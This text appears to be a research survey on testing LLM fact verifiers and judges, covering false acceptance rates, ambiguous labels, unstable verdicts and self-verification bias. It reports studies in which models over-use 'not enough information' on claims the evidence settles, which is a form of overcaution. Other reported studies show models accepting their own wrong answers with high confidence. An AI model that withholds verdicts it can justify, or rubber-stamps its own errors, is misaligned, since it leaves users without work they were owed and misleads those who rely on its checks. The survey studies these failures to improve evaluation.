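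*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found a sharper split among judges that marked answers to very hard exam questions and were given the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. On the 124 items where almost all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so bias towards a model from the same family is one possible explanation.

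Models aren't always lenient either. For *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents, and every model's programs were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. The best accepted 70.2% of valid solutions. *LiveFact* (2026) allowed GPT-5.2 to call news claims ambiguous. Of the claims that the evidence explicitly contradicted, GPT-5.2 accepted only 0.22% but called 10.6% ambiguous. A test that allows only two verdicts can't distinguish such caution from a wrong answer.

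### Wrong labels and ambiguous statements

When a verifier disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used language models to look for wrong labels. Four models judged every item. If at least one disagreed with the label, three automated judges assessed its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. This left 344 items on which a model had contradicted the label with apparently sound reasoning. Two people then reviewed each of these, taking about four minutes per item.

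Only 68 of the 344 were model errors. Another 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of the full collection), and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). An item could be ambiguous because the document gave incomplete information, a word had several meanings, the answer depended on outside knowledge, or it was unclear how far a number could be rounded. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original benchmarks, since they had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and had not reviewed every item by hand.

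Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items to a separate set, GrayFacts. They called the cleaned set ClearFacts. Cleaning changed the ranking of the nine verifiers they compared. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second place to fifth. Its score, the average of its F1 for the two labels, rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but that of OpenAI's o1 rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4. The cleaning may favour general-purpose models, because people reviewed only items on which such a model had disagreed with the label. Seo and colleagues reduced this risk by not ranking the four models that had found these items.

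On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. These scores are low partly because an item could enter the set only if a model had contradicted its label. Agreement between the two strongest models is more informative, and it doesn't depend on the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear items and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

None of these verifiers could answer "not sure". That is arguably the right verdict for an ambiguous statement, but it can never match a label of "true" or "false". Suppose 91 of the 1,000 statements in the table are ambiguous, close to the 9.1% above, and the verifier answered "not sure" to all of them. Excluding them would raise its coverage from 86% to 94.6% (860 out of 909).

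Suppose a second verifier gives the same verdicts on the other 909 statements but guesses on the 91 ambiguous ones, and 46 of its guesses match the labels. If "not sure" counts as an error, the second verifier's accuracy is 80.6%, against 76% for the cautious verifier, but its selective error is also higher, at 15.2% instead of 11.6%. The two measures rank the verifiers in opposite orders solely because of statements with no clear answer. A developer can avoid this by giving ambiguous statements their own row in the table and counting how often each verifier answers "not sure" there.

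Seo and colleagues also added nine worked examples to the prompt, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". This improved all but one of the models. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3 on ClearFacts, and o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result of any model. The gain didn't depend on the particular examples chosen, since GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets. The examples also changed how models treated ambiguous items. When the verdict depended on outside knowledge, o1 accepted 84.4% of statements without the examples and 53.1% with them.

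An unbalanced set of examples can distort a judge's verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers under review fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples. Skewing the examples towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy of the model under test by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, but did not make the judge agree more with humans. An equal skew towards "no" had no such effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different sets.

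### How few false statements a sample holds

The false acceptance rate depends only on the false statements, and there may be very few of them. Niwa and colleagues paid for 1,913 claims to obtain 250 refuted ones, at about $57 each. False statements become rarer as generators improve. In the audit of 20,092 claims from the model-written encyclopedia in *LLMpedia*, sources contradicted fewer than 2%. A random sample of 500 such claims would contain fewer than ten false ones on average.

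The next table shows how this affects an observed false acceptance rate of 30%. The 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The table uses the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small counts.

| False statements | Accepted | 95% interval | Sample needed if 20% are false | Sample needed if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
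| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% | 50 | 500 |
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% | 5,000 | 50,000 |

With 100 statements, 20 of them false, a developer can't tell a verifier that accepts a sixth of false statements from one that accepts half. Even in the 1,000-statement example, the false acceptance rate could be anywhere between 24% and 37%, although the false rejection rate, measured on 800 true statements, is between 3.7% and 6.7%. A result with no errors is also uncertain. In *CertClaim* (2026), which tests ways to detect whether a provider has secretly swapped the model it sells, some methods raised no false alarms on 36 honest services, but the interval for their false alarm rate still runs from 0% to 9.7%.

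These intervals are valid only if the statements are independent, but statements from one answer often share a topic and a mistake. Intervals that account for this are usually wider than those in the table. Niwa and colleagues' 1,913 claims come from only 85 questions, so their significance tests resample whole questions instead of single claims.

A developer can collect more false statements without labelling thousands of true ones by sampling extra statements from topics where the generator often errs. This gives a larger sample for estimating the false acceptance rate, but the developer must recalculate coverage and selective error for the mix of statements expected in use. Choosing the extra statements by the verifier's own verdicts would spoil the test, because checking only those that received a no would miss every false statement the verifier accepted.

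### Whether the same verdict comes back

A test also has to show whether the verifier gives the same answer twice. Developers usually set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often language models acting as judges changed their verdicts between runs on 29 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

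Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often verdicts still change between identical runs when the temperature is zero and the model version is fixed. Four models each compared pairs of responses in ten identical runs. The share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts on an item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may be too low, because the provider could have returned some stored answers. The variation probably arises in the servers, where other requests processed at the same moment can slightly alter the arithmetic, but Ayyagari did not test this.

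The changes were concentrated in a minority of close calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.9% of verdicts on one benchmark differed between runs, and about one item in eight accounted for all of them. Totals were far steadier, and no model switched between beating the reference model and losing to it across the ten runs. These judges were choosing the better response, not checking facts, but a factuality score over hundreds of statements should likewise change little from run to run. A single verdict, such as one used to decide whether to delete a sentence, is less reliable.

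Rewording has a similar effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed modestly, but for some models and benchmarks, more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong answers. The models were answering questions, not verifying statements, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a verifier.

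Replacing the model changes more verdicts than rewording the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, changing the level of detail in the prompt altered 2.5% of verdicts on average and 17.5% of those on ambiguous items. Changing the model altered 4.1% on average and 36.5% on ambiguous items. A newer version of a model isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four datasets and found no reliable gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

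Repeating the question and taking a majority vote removes some random variation but few mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from the small model Qwen3-1.7B instead of one, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it tended to make the same mistake each time.

Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing an interval for the share of verdicts that change. A provider can also withdraw a fixed version of a model, as happened during the study to one that Ayyagari had planned to use. A developer who keeps the labelled sample can use it to measure both of the replacement's error rates before relying on its verdicts.

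## Whether verifiers say "not sure" when they should

Counting a verifier's "not sure" verdicts doesn't show whether it gives them for the right statements. A verifier can rule a statement true or false when the evidence leaves it open, or say "not sure" when the evidence settles it. The same model often makes both errors, and changes that reduce one can increase the other.

### Deciding claims when the evidence conflicts

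Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured under-use of "not sure" verdicts on 285 AVeriTeC claims. The dataset's annotators had labelled 150 as conflicting, 35 as lacking evidence, 50 as supported and 50 as refuted. The verifiers received the evidence the annotators had collected, so a failed search can't explain a wrong verdict.

Xu first tested a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which decided by majority vote. When the only labels were "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info", the panel gave a decisive verdict on 88.7% of the conflicting claims. Adding "conflicting" as a fourth label cut this to 18.7%, or 28 claims. Most of the decisive verdicts therefore occurred because the panel had no way to report a conflict.

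One of the 28 remaining claims was "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The fourth label also lowered the panel's accuracy on the 100 claims with one-sided evidence from 95% to 78%, mainly because the panel now called 17 of them conflicting. Its coverage of all 285 claims fell from 84.6% to 39.6%, and its selective error fell from 60.6% to 31.0%. Of the 35 decisive verdicts that were still wrong, 34 were on claims that should not have received one, and only one confused true with false. Conflicting claims make up over half of this sample but only about 6% of AVeriTeC's test claims, so selective error would probably be much lower on a more typical mix.

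Majority voting hid some of the doubt. The panel gave decisive verdicts on 28 conflicting claims, and complete votes exist for 27 of them. All three models chose the same side on 14 of these, and on the other 13 two models outvoted one that had declined to choose. A stricter rule, under which a single vote for "conflicting" blocks a decisive verdict, lowered the share of conflicting claims that received one from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

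Xu then tested four newer models individually. The table shows how often each verifier gave a decisive verdict on claims that should not have received one, according to their labels.

| Verifier | Conflicting evidence, detailed prompt | Conflicting evidence, neutral prompt | Insufficient evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three older models | 18.7% | not tested | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
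| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The last column rests on 35 claims, so GPT-5.6 Terra's true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. These results don't establish that models handle missing evidence better than conflicting evidence. On a second dataset, VitaminC-Mixed, the four models decided 24% to 38% of claims with conflicting evidence and 38% to 48% of claims with insufficient evidence. But Xu built that dataset's conflicts by joining Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, so in some cases the newer sentence may be correct.

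The prompt's wording made a large difference. The detailed prompt contains a list of four situations that count as conflicting, an instruction not to reduce them to "refutes", and three worked examples. The neutral prompt contains only the four labels, each with a brief explanation. A third version keeps the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction about "refutes" but omits the list and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with this version as with the detailed prompt, while gpt-oss-120b rose to 61.7% and Mistral Small 4 to 46.7%.

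Some of the increase under the neutral prompt may come from a difference in definitions. Given only a brief explanation of "conflicting", a model may reasonably answer "supports" for a claim that is true but misleading, which AVeriTeC labels as conflicting. Xu is also inconsistent about the side effects. In one passage, models wrongly called fewer one-sided claims conflicting under the neutral prompt, and in another, they did so under the detailed prompt.

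The rates in the table may be too high for verifiers that check single facts after a program has split the text. Under the detailed prompt, a claim is conflicting if the evidence supports one part and refutes another, as when a claim gives the wrong number of flu deaths for one year and the right number for the next. Splitting such a claim into two statements removes the conflict.

### Noticing a conflict and deciding anyway

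A verifier might give a definite verdict on a claim with conflicting evidence because it missed the conflict, or because it detected the conflict and chose a side anyway. To find out which, Xu gave each of the four newer models the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation, without its earlier verdict or any verdict labels. Each model had to state whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and quote a passage for each.

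GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims it had decided (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45 (62%). The two models reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of the one-sided claims they had decided correctly, so they weren't just answering yes to everything.

The test was inconclusive for the other two models. Xu had required in advance that a model recognise at least 70% of the conflicts it had itself labelled "conflicting", but gpt-oss-120b recognised 56% and Mistral Small 4 recognised 54%.

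Asking a model whether the evidence conflicts draws its attention to the conflict, so a yes doesn't prove that the model had noticed it when it gave its verdict. A second experiment comes closer to showing that models notice the conflict beforehand. Each model listed the evidence for and against a claim, then received its own list and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a definite verdict on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence against that verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 had done the same for 23 of 33.

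Listing the evidence helped somewhat, which matters for any prompt that asks for both sides before the verdict. The share of claims with conflicting evidence that GPT-5.6 Terra still decided one way or the other fell from 29.3% to 18.0%. The share fell from 30.2% to 22.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 48.3% to 38.9% for gpt-oss-120b, while Mistral Small 4 showed no improvement. But GPT-5.6 Terra also called more one-sided claims conflicting, 20% instead of 9%. It made 11 more errors of this kind and 17 fewer of the first kind. gpt-oss-120b improved without this increase, so developers need to measure both kinds of error for the model they use.

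All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has confirmed that the claims labelled "conflicting" are labelled correctly. The dataset's annotators agreed well overall, but their agreement on this label is unknown. Xu planned an independent human check but completed only a trial round, in which two people applied the same written rules to 20 claims. One found three conflicting claims and the other found two, with none in common. Some verdicts Xu counts as errors may therefore be right. Comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the rates, because every prompt is judged against the same labels.

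The hosting service can also affect the rate. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two services, it gave the same verdict on only 78% of claims. It decided 48.3% of the conflicting claims on one service and 38.8% on the other.

### "Not sure" when the evidence is sufficient

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examines the opposite error, in which a model answers "not enough information" despite having the evidence to decide. The study tested the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. To make the evidence easy to find, the system searched small collections built from material the datasets' annotators had used. The simplest version, which searched once and then gave a verdict, labelled 34 claims "not enough information" that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The model had received the complete evidence for 33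 of them.

The model itself declined to decide 15 of the 33. It gave a decisive verdict on the other 18, but a validation rule in the surrounding program replaced each of those verdicts with "not enough information". The rules do this when the rest of the model's reply doesn't justify its verdict, and they can't substitute any other verdict.

One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the sentence refuted the claim and marked it that way, but then wrote "supported" as its verdict. Because the model had marked no passage as supporting the claim, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

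The same thing happened with four other claims. In all five cases, a program that derived the verdict from the model's own assessment of each passage would have got the right answer.

Another rule accounted for eight of the 18. It checks whether the sources show who said what, and it is triggered by words on a list of reporting verbs. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the noun "states" matched a verb on the list. Across all 293 claims, this rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The researchers had also used these claims while developing the system, so the results might differ on new ones.

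When the model itself declined to judge a claim, it was often because the evidence implied the answer without stating it, an inference the annotators had accepted. For example, the model did not reject the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film when a passage described it as science fiction. In four other cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model's response was that the passages did not address the event itself. Another four cases required a step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage.

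The researchers used Claude to sort these cases and did not validate the categories independently. The film example is also debatable, since a film can belong to both genres. So some apparent over-use of "not sure" is a disagreement about how much proof a verdict needs.

Other models over-used the label too. The researchers gave ten models the same claims and evidence, and 215 of the claims had a decisive reference label. Each model's final verdict was "not enough information" on between 17 and 82 of those 215 claims (8% to 38%). Across all ten models there were 476 such verdicts. Validation rules caused 85 of them, and the models chose the label themselves in the other 391. The researchers did not check whether the evidence was complete, so some of the caution may have been justified.

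### Larger models are not reliably better at this

In a separate experiment, the same research group compared models of different sizes as verifiers on 300 AVeriTeC claims (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*). Each claim came with the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 without enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence.

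| | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, out of 300 | 186 | 156 |
| "Not enough information" verdicts | 93 | 151 |
| Decisive verdicts | 203 | 146 |
| Share of decisive verdicts that were correct | 75% | 81% |
| Supported claims judged correctly, out of 105 | 72 | 44 |

The larger model was slightly more accurate when it reached a verdict, but it answered "not enough information" far more often. One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had received eight months in jail. The evidence described the incident and gave the same jail term for "the pair", but didn't name them. The smaller model accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap. The larger one answered "not enough information" because nothing linked those names to the incident.

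The larger model followed the prompt more literally by requiring evidence for the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the smaller model, which may have given that model an advantage. They also switched off the models' reasoning output, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

*Veri-R1* found the opposite among models that search for their own evidence. In both the Qwen and Llama families, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters recognised fewer "not enough info" claims than those with 3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often labelled such claims "refute" instead. A model's size therefore doesn't predict whether it will say "not sure" too often or too rarely.

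### What happens when the evidence is missing

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested directly whether verifiers say "not sure" too rarely, by removing the annotators' evidence and leaving only the passages written for other claims. A verifier that relies on its evidence should then say "not sure" almost every time. The smaller model still decided 43 of the 300 claims (14%), and the larger one decided 21 (7%). Both had decided far more with the evidence present, so they responded to its absence. The larger model was more reluctant to decide in both conditions, which suggests that it has a higher threshold for deciding rather than a much better ability to recognise when evidence is missing.

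Many of these unsupported verdicts were still right. The smaller model matched the reference label on 27 of its 43 claims and the larger one on 17 of its 21. Giving every claim in the sample the same verdict would match at most 35% of the labels, so the models were probably doing more than guessing. They may have used facts learned in training, against the prompt's instructions. A passage written for another claim may also have contained useful information.

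Errors are hard to count when a verifier answers from memory. A correct answer from memory is useful if the verifier's job is to judge whether a claim is true, but it is a failure if the job is to judge whether the supplied evidence supports the claim, because the verifier would have given the same answer whatever the document said.

The models may have seen some of the fact-checks behind AVeriTeC's claims in training, so some correct verdicts may come from memory rather than from the evidence provided. Memory would probably help less with obscure statements, so a verifier that ignores missing evidence could be wrong more often on those. A test built on invented facts would rule out memory as the source of a correct verdict, because no model could have seen those facts in training.

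A verifier that must quote its evidence can still decide claims it should decline. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a system in which two roles propose quotations for or against a claim, an auditor decides what each quotation shows, and a program derives the verdict. With the smaller model in every role, the system decided 38 claims after the researchers removed the evidence. One was the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The system found a passage about an unrelated story from "a prank website called React 365", treated the website as the source of the vegan claim, and rejected the claim. Both models declined this claim when they judged it alone.

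### What happens when a verifier can search

Search gives a verifier more evidence, but can also make it decide too readily. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o check 697 claims from news stories it had written. The researchers had planted errors in the prompts for the stories, and 532 of the claims were false. GPT-4o judged each claim first from memory, then with Google search results. The memory prompt asked only whether a claim was accurate or false, so when GPT-4o gave no assessment, it had not been offered that option.

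| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |
| Correct verdict | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) |
| Correct verdict with wrong reasoning | 5 (0.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| Wrong verdict | 33 (4.7%) | 92 (13%) |
| True claims judged false, out of 165 | 4 | 24 |
| False claims judged true, out of 532 | 29 | 68 |

With search, coverage rose from 55% to 84%, but selective error also rose, from 8.6% to 15.7%. The entire gain in correct verdicts came from false claims. Among true claims, the number that GPT-4o judged correctly with sound reasoning fell from 143 to 111, and the number it left unassessed rose from 18 to 29.

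Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. The search found no results for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still judged 74 of them true or false. It was right on 64, but about three quarters of all the claims were false, so guessing "false" was usually safe. In a text whose statements are mostly true, guessing "false" without evidence would reject many true statements.

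The prompt may have encouraged this guessing. It introduced the search results and then showed an empty list, which GPT-4o could have treated as evidence that the claim was false. A developer can prevent such guesses by having the program record "not sure" whenever a search returns nothing.

A larger body of evidence had a similar effect on a newer model than GPT-4o, the Qwen model in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. When the whole of Wikipedia replaced the small collections, the model's correct verdicts on "not enough information" claims fell from 24 to 6 out of 34 in FEVER, and from 25 to 8 out of 31 in FEVER 2.0. It gave decisive verdicts on 48 of the 51 such claims that it got wrong with the full Wikipedia. On the 128 supported and refuted claims, it got 101 right in both conditions.

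The small collections had made it easy for the model to answer "not sure", because they held nothing about the subject of 39 of the 65 "not enough information" claims. The full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and the model often gave a decisive verdict after reading them. The researchers didn't check whether the pages justified these verdicts, so some may be correct. Developers should still include test statements for which the search finds related but inconclusive evidence, because a test in which it finds nothing relevant is likely to make the verifier look more careful than it will be in use.

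### The same verifier with and without the option

Few studies run the same verifier on the same statements with and without a third verdict. Xu's panel comes close, but it could answer "not enough info" throughout, so the comparison shows only the effect of adding "conflicting". Allen and colleagues made a comparison with a true-or-false prompt, but that prompt changed the question as well as the possible answers.

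*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, using general true-or-false questions. It first let models answer "Unknown", then repeated the questions they had answered that way without giving them that option. The models answered between 52.5% and 83.4% of these questions correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

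At the low end of that range, the models had good reason to answer "Unknown". At the high end, they often answered "Unknown" when they knew enough to give the correct answer. In 40.6% of these cases, the correct answer could even be read from the reasoning the model wrote before answering "Unknown". But even at the high end, about one in six forced answers was wrong, so whether the model should have declined depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

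Question format also affected how often models declined to answer. They chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of true-or-false questions but on at most 7.4% of questions with four possible answers, and question difficulty explained only part of this pattern. Unnecessary "not sure" verdicts therefore appear to be more common in the true-or-false format, which fact verification uses. The verdict still carries some information, because models chose "Unknown" more often when a question had no known answer.

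### Whether confidence reveals the mistakes

Xu found that verifiers were only slightly less confident when they wrongly decided a claim, which limits how well a program could catch these errors by checking confidence. The older panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly decided a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it correctly decided a one-sided claim. Rejecting every decisive verdict below 0.90 would have removed 12 of the 28 wrong verdicts on conflicting claims, but also 13 of the 78 correct verdicts on one-sided ones.

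The panel was nevertheless well calibrated on the one-sided claims, where its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. Good calibration on such claims doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall when the evidence conflicts. For example, a model can be confident that the claim about face masks is mostly false and still overlook the exception. Developers should check calibration separately on claims with conflicting evidence and on claims with too little evidence.

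Token probabilities were even less useful. Xu examined the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned when it wrote its verdict. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens for any of the 57 conflicting claims that the model wrongly decided in that run. The model had written out its reasoning and settled on a side before it wrote the verdict, so a low probability for "conflicting" at that point doesn't show that the model never considered it.

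A model's confidence is also a poor guide to which of its "not sure" verdicts are right. *Veri-R1* compared verdicts that a model gave a probability below 0.85 with those it gave a probability above 0.95. The more confident verdicts were more accurate for "support" and "refute", but not consistently for "not enough info", where the Qwen and Llama models' more confident verdicts were less accurate. The models were small, so larger ones may behave differently. But a developer who rechecks only the least confident "not sure" verdicts could miss many of the mistaken ones.

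A much newer model showed similar overconfidence on a related legal task. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct holding (legal conclusion) from a list, or abstain if none was right. When the list contained no correct holding, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Making it abstain whenever its confidence was below 0.90 considerably reduced these wrong choices, whereas the trade-off with Xu's panel was poor. *Commit or Abstain?* warns that developers need labelled data to find such a cutoff.

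## Checking a model's own statements and those of its siblings

Developers often check a text with the same model that wrote it, or with another model from the same company. Such a verifier may accept a false statement for any of three reasons.

- It is lenient in general and accepts many false statements, whoever wrote them.
- It prefers its own text, so it accepts familiar wording or style more readily, whether or not the statement is true.
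- It shares the generator's mistake. If a model learned in training that a bridge opened in 1932, when it really opened in 1937, it may write 1932 and later confirm it.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A stricter prompt may reduce leniency, and rewording the statement may weaken a preference for familiar text. Neither change corrects a false date that both the generator and the verifier learned.

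### Separating the three effects

In the invented example below, models A and B each judge all the false statements that both of them wrote.

| | False statements by A | False statements by B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by verifier A | 80% | 60% |
| Accepted by verifier B | 40% | 50% |

Verifier A accepts 70% of false statements on average and verifier B accepts 45%, so A is more lenient. The verifiers accept 60% of the false statements written by A and 55% of those written by B, perhaps because A's are more plausible. Neither difference explains why each verifier is relatively more likely to accept its own false statements. On average, the models accept 65% of their own false statements and 50% of each other's, a difference of 15 percentage points.

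That excess could come from a preference for familiar text or from shared mistakes, and two further tests help to tell which. In the first, A judges the same falsehood in another model's words. If A accepts "1932" just as often, the date explains the verdict. If A accepts it less often, A's own wording contributed. In the second, A answers "When did the bridge open?" without seeing the statement. If it answers 1932, it has the date wrong too.

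Accepting more of its own true statements than of another model's is only weak evidence that a model is biased toward its own text. An unbiased model would also accept more of its own, because it has usually learned the facts it got right and may not have learned the facts another model got right.

### A model checking its own answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this comparison with six small vision-language models. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations.

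To control for leniency, Jin and colleagues had all six models check each of 20,394 wrong answers without revealing which model had written it. They then used a regression to adjust for how lenient each verifier was, how easily each generator's errors were accepted, and differences between individual questions and answers. After these adjustments, every model had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself. The increase ranged from a factor of 2.3 for Lingshu-7B to 8.5 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

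Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a verifier has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer from another model, the odds are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives a 78% chance of accepting a comparable wrong answer of its own, and multiplying them by 8.5 gives 93%. Jain and colleagues' regression for correcting judges' scores doesn't account for this effect.

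A smaller test used 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was 10.5 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that models' general preference for their own output can't fully explain why they accept their own errors more often. Results varied widely between models. For Gemma-4-E4B, the difference was 26 points larger on wrong answers than on right ones, but for Phi-4-Multimodal it was 7 points smaller. For MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main analysis, it was about the same on both.

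The strongest evidence for shared mistakes comes from tests in which a model solved a problem again after answering it wrongly, without seeing its first answer. The new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were correct. Because the first answer was hidden, a preference for the model's own text can't explain this.

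Such errors can also persist when a model uses its own verdicts to revise its work. Jin and colleagues had each model answer, check its answer and revise it over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, and at most 5.9% ended up corrected.

These rates may not apply to a fact verifier that works on text, because the models were small and the questions depended on fine visual details. Five models were tested on both medical and general images, and their false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on the medical ones. The verifiers also had no search tool, so a second look at the image gave them no new information. A text verifier is in a similar position only if it works from memory instead of searching.

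### Verifier gain

The nearest text-only counterpart is a study by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, of 37 models on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, mathematics and factual knowledge. It compares models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − generator accuracy,

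where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Gain predicts how much accuracy improves if the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. For a developer who deletes every statement the verifier rejects, the same formula gives the rise in the share of true statements.

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones. With a false acceptance rate of 40%, the verifier accepts 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so its precision is 77%, which is 17 points above the generator's 60% accuracy. With a false acceptance rate of 70%, it accepts 28 wrong answers, and its precision falls to 66%, a gain of 6 points.

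If *g* is the generator's accuracy, *a* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

gain = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*f*) − *g*.

For a given generator, the gain depends only on the ratio of *f* to *a*. A verifier that accepts 45% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones therefore also gains 17 points, although it rejects 33 of the 60 right answers. That may be acceptable if the generator can try again, but a developer who uses the verifier to delete sentences from a finished text would lose many correct ones. Developers should report the false rejection rate along with the gain.

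Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The strongest families tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from self-checking.

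One possible reason is that these models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses a mistake during the first check, it may well miss it again during a second.

Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own solutions resembled the generator's. This held both within and between model families. They measured the similarity of 12 models' solutions by converting the text into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions.

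The comparison between families is less well controlled than Jin and colleagues' experiment. Each average combines generators of different ability, and a strong model may gain more from checking other families partly because weaker models' errors are easier to spot. The study also treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from Alibaba, so its cross-family results include some sibling pairs. This probably understates the benefit of using an unrelated verifier.

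The gain from any of these pairings depends on the type of task. Sudoku and mathematics problems gave larger gains than questions on science, social science and general knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, even if finding it was hard. Checking from memory who won a prize takes the same knowledge as naming the winner, so verifying facts without search is among the less promising uses.

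### How siblings inflate scores without favouring each other

A verifier can overrate its siblings without reading what they wrote. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key to grade other models. The judging model only answered the questions, so a preference for familiar text could not affect the grades. The judge still inflated the scores of most models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate models.

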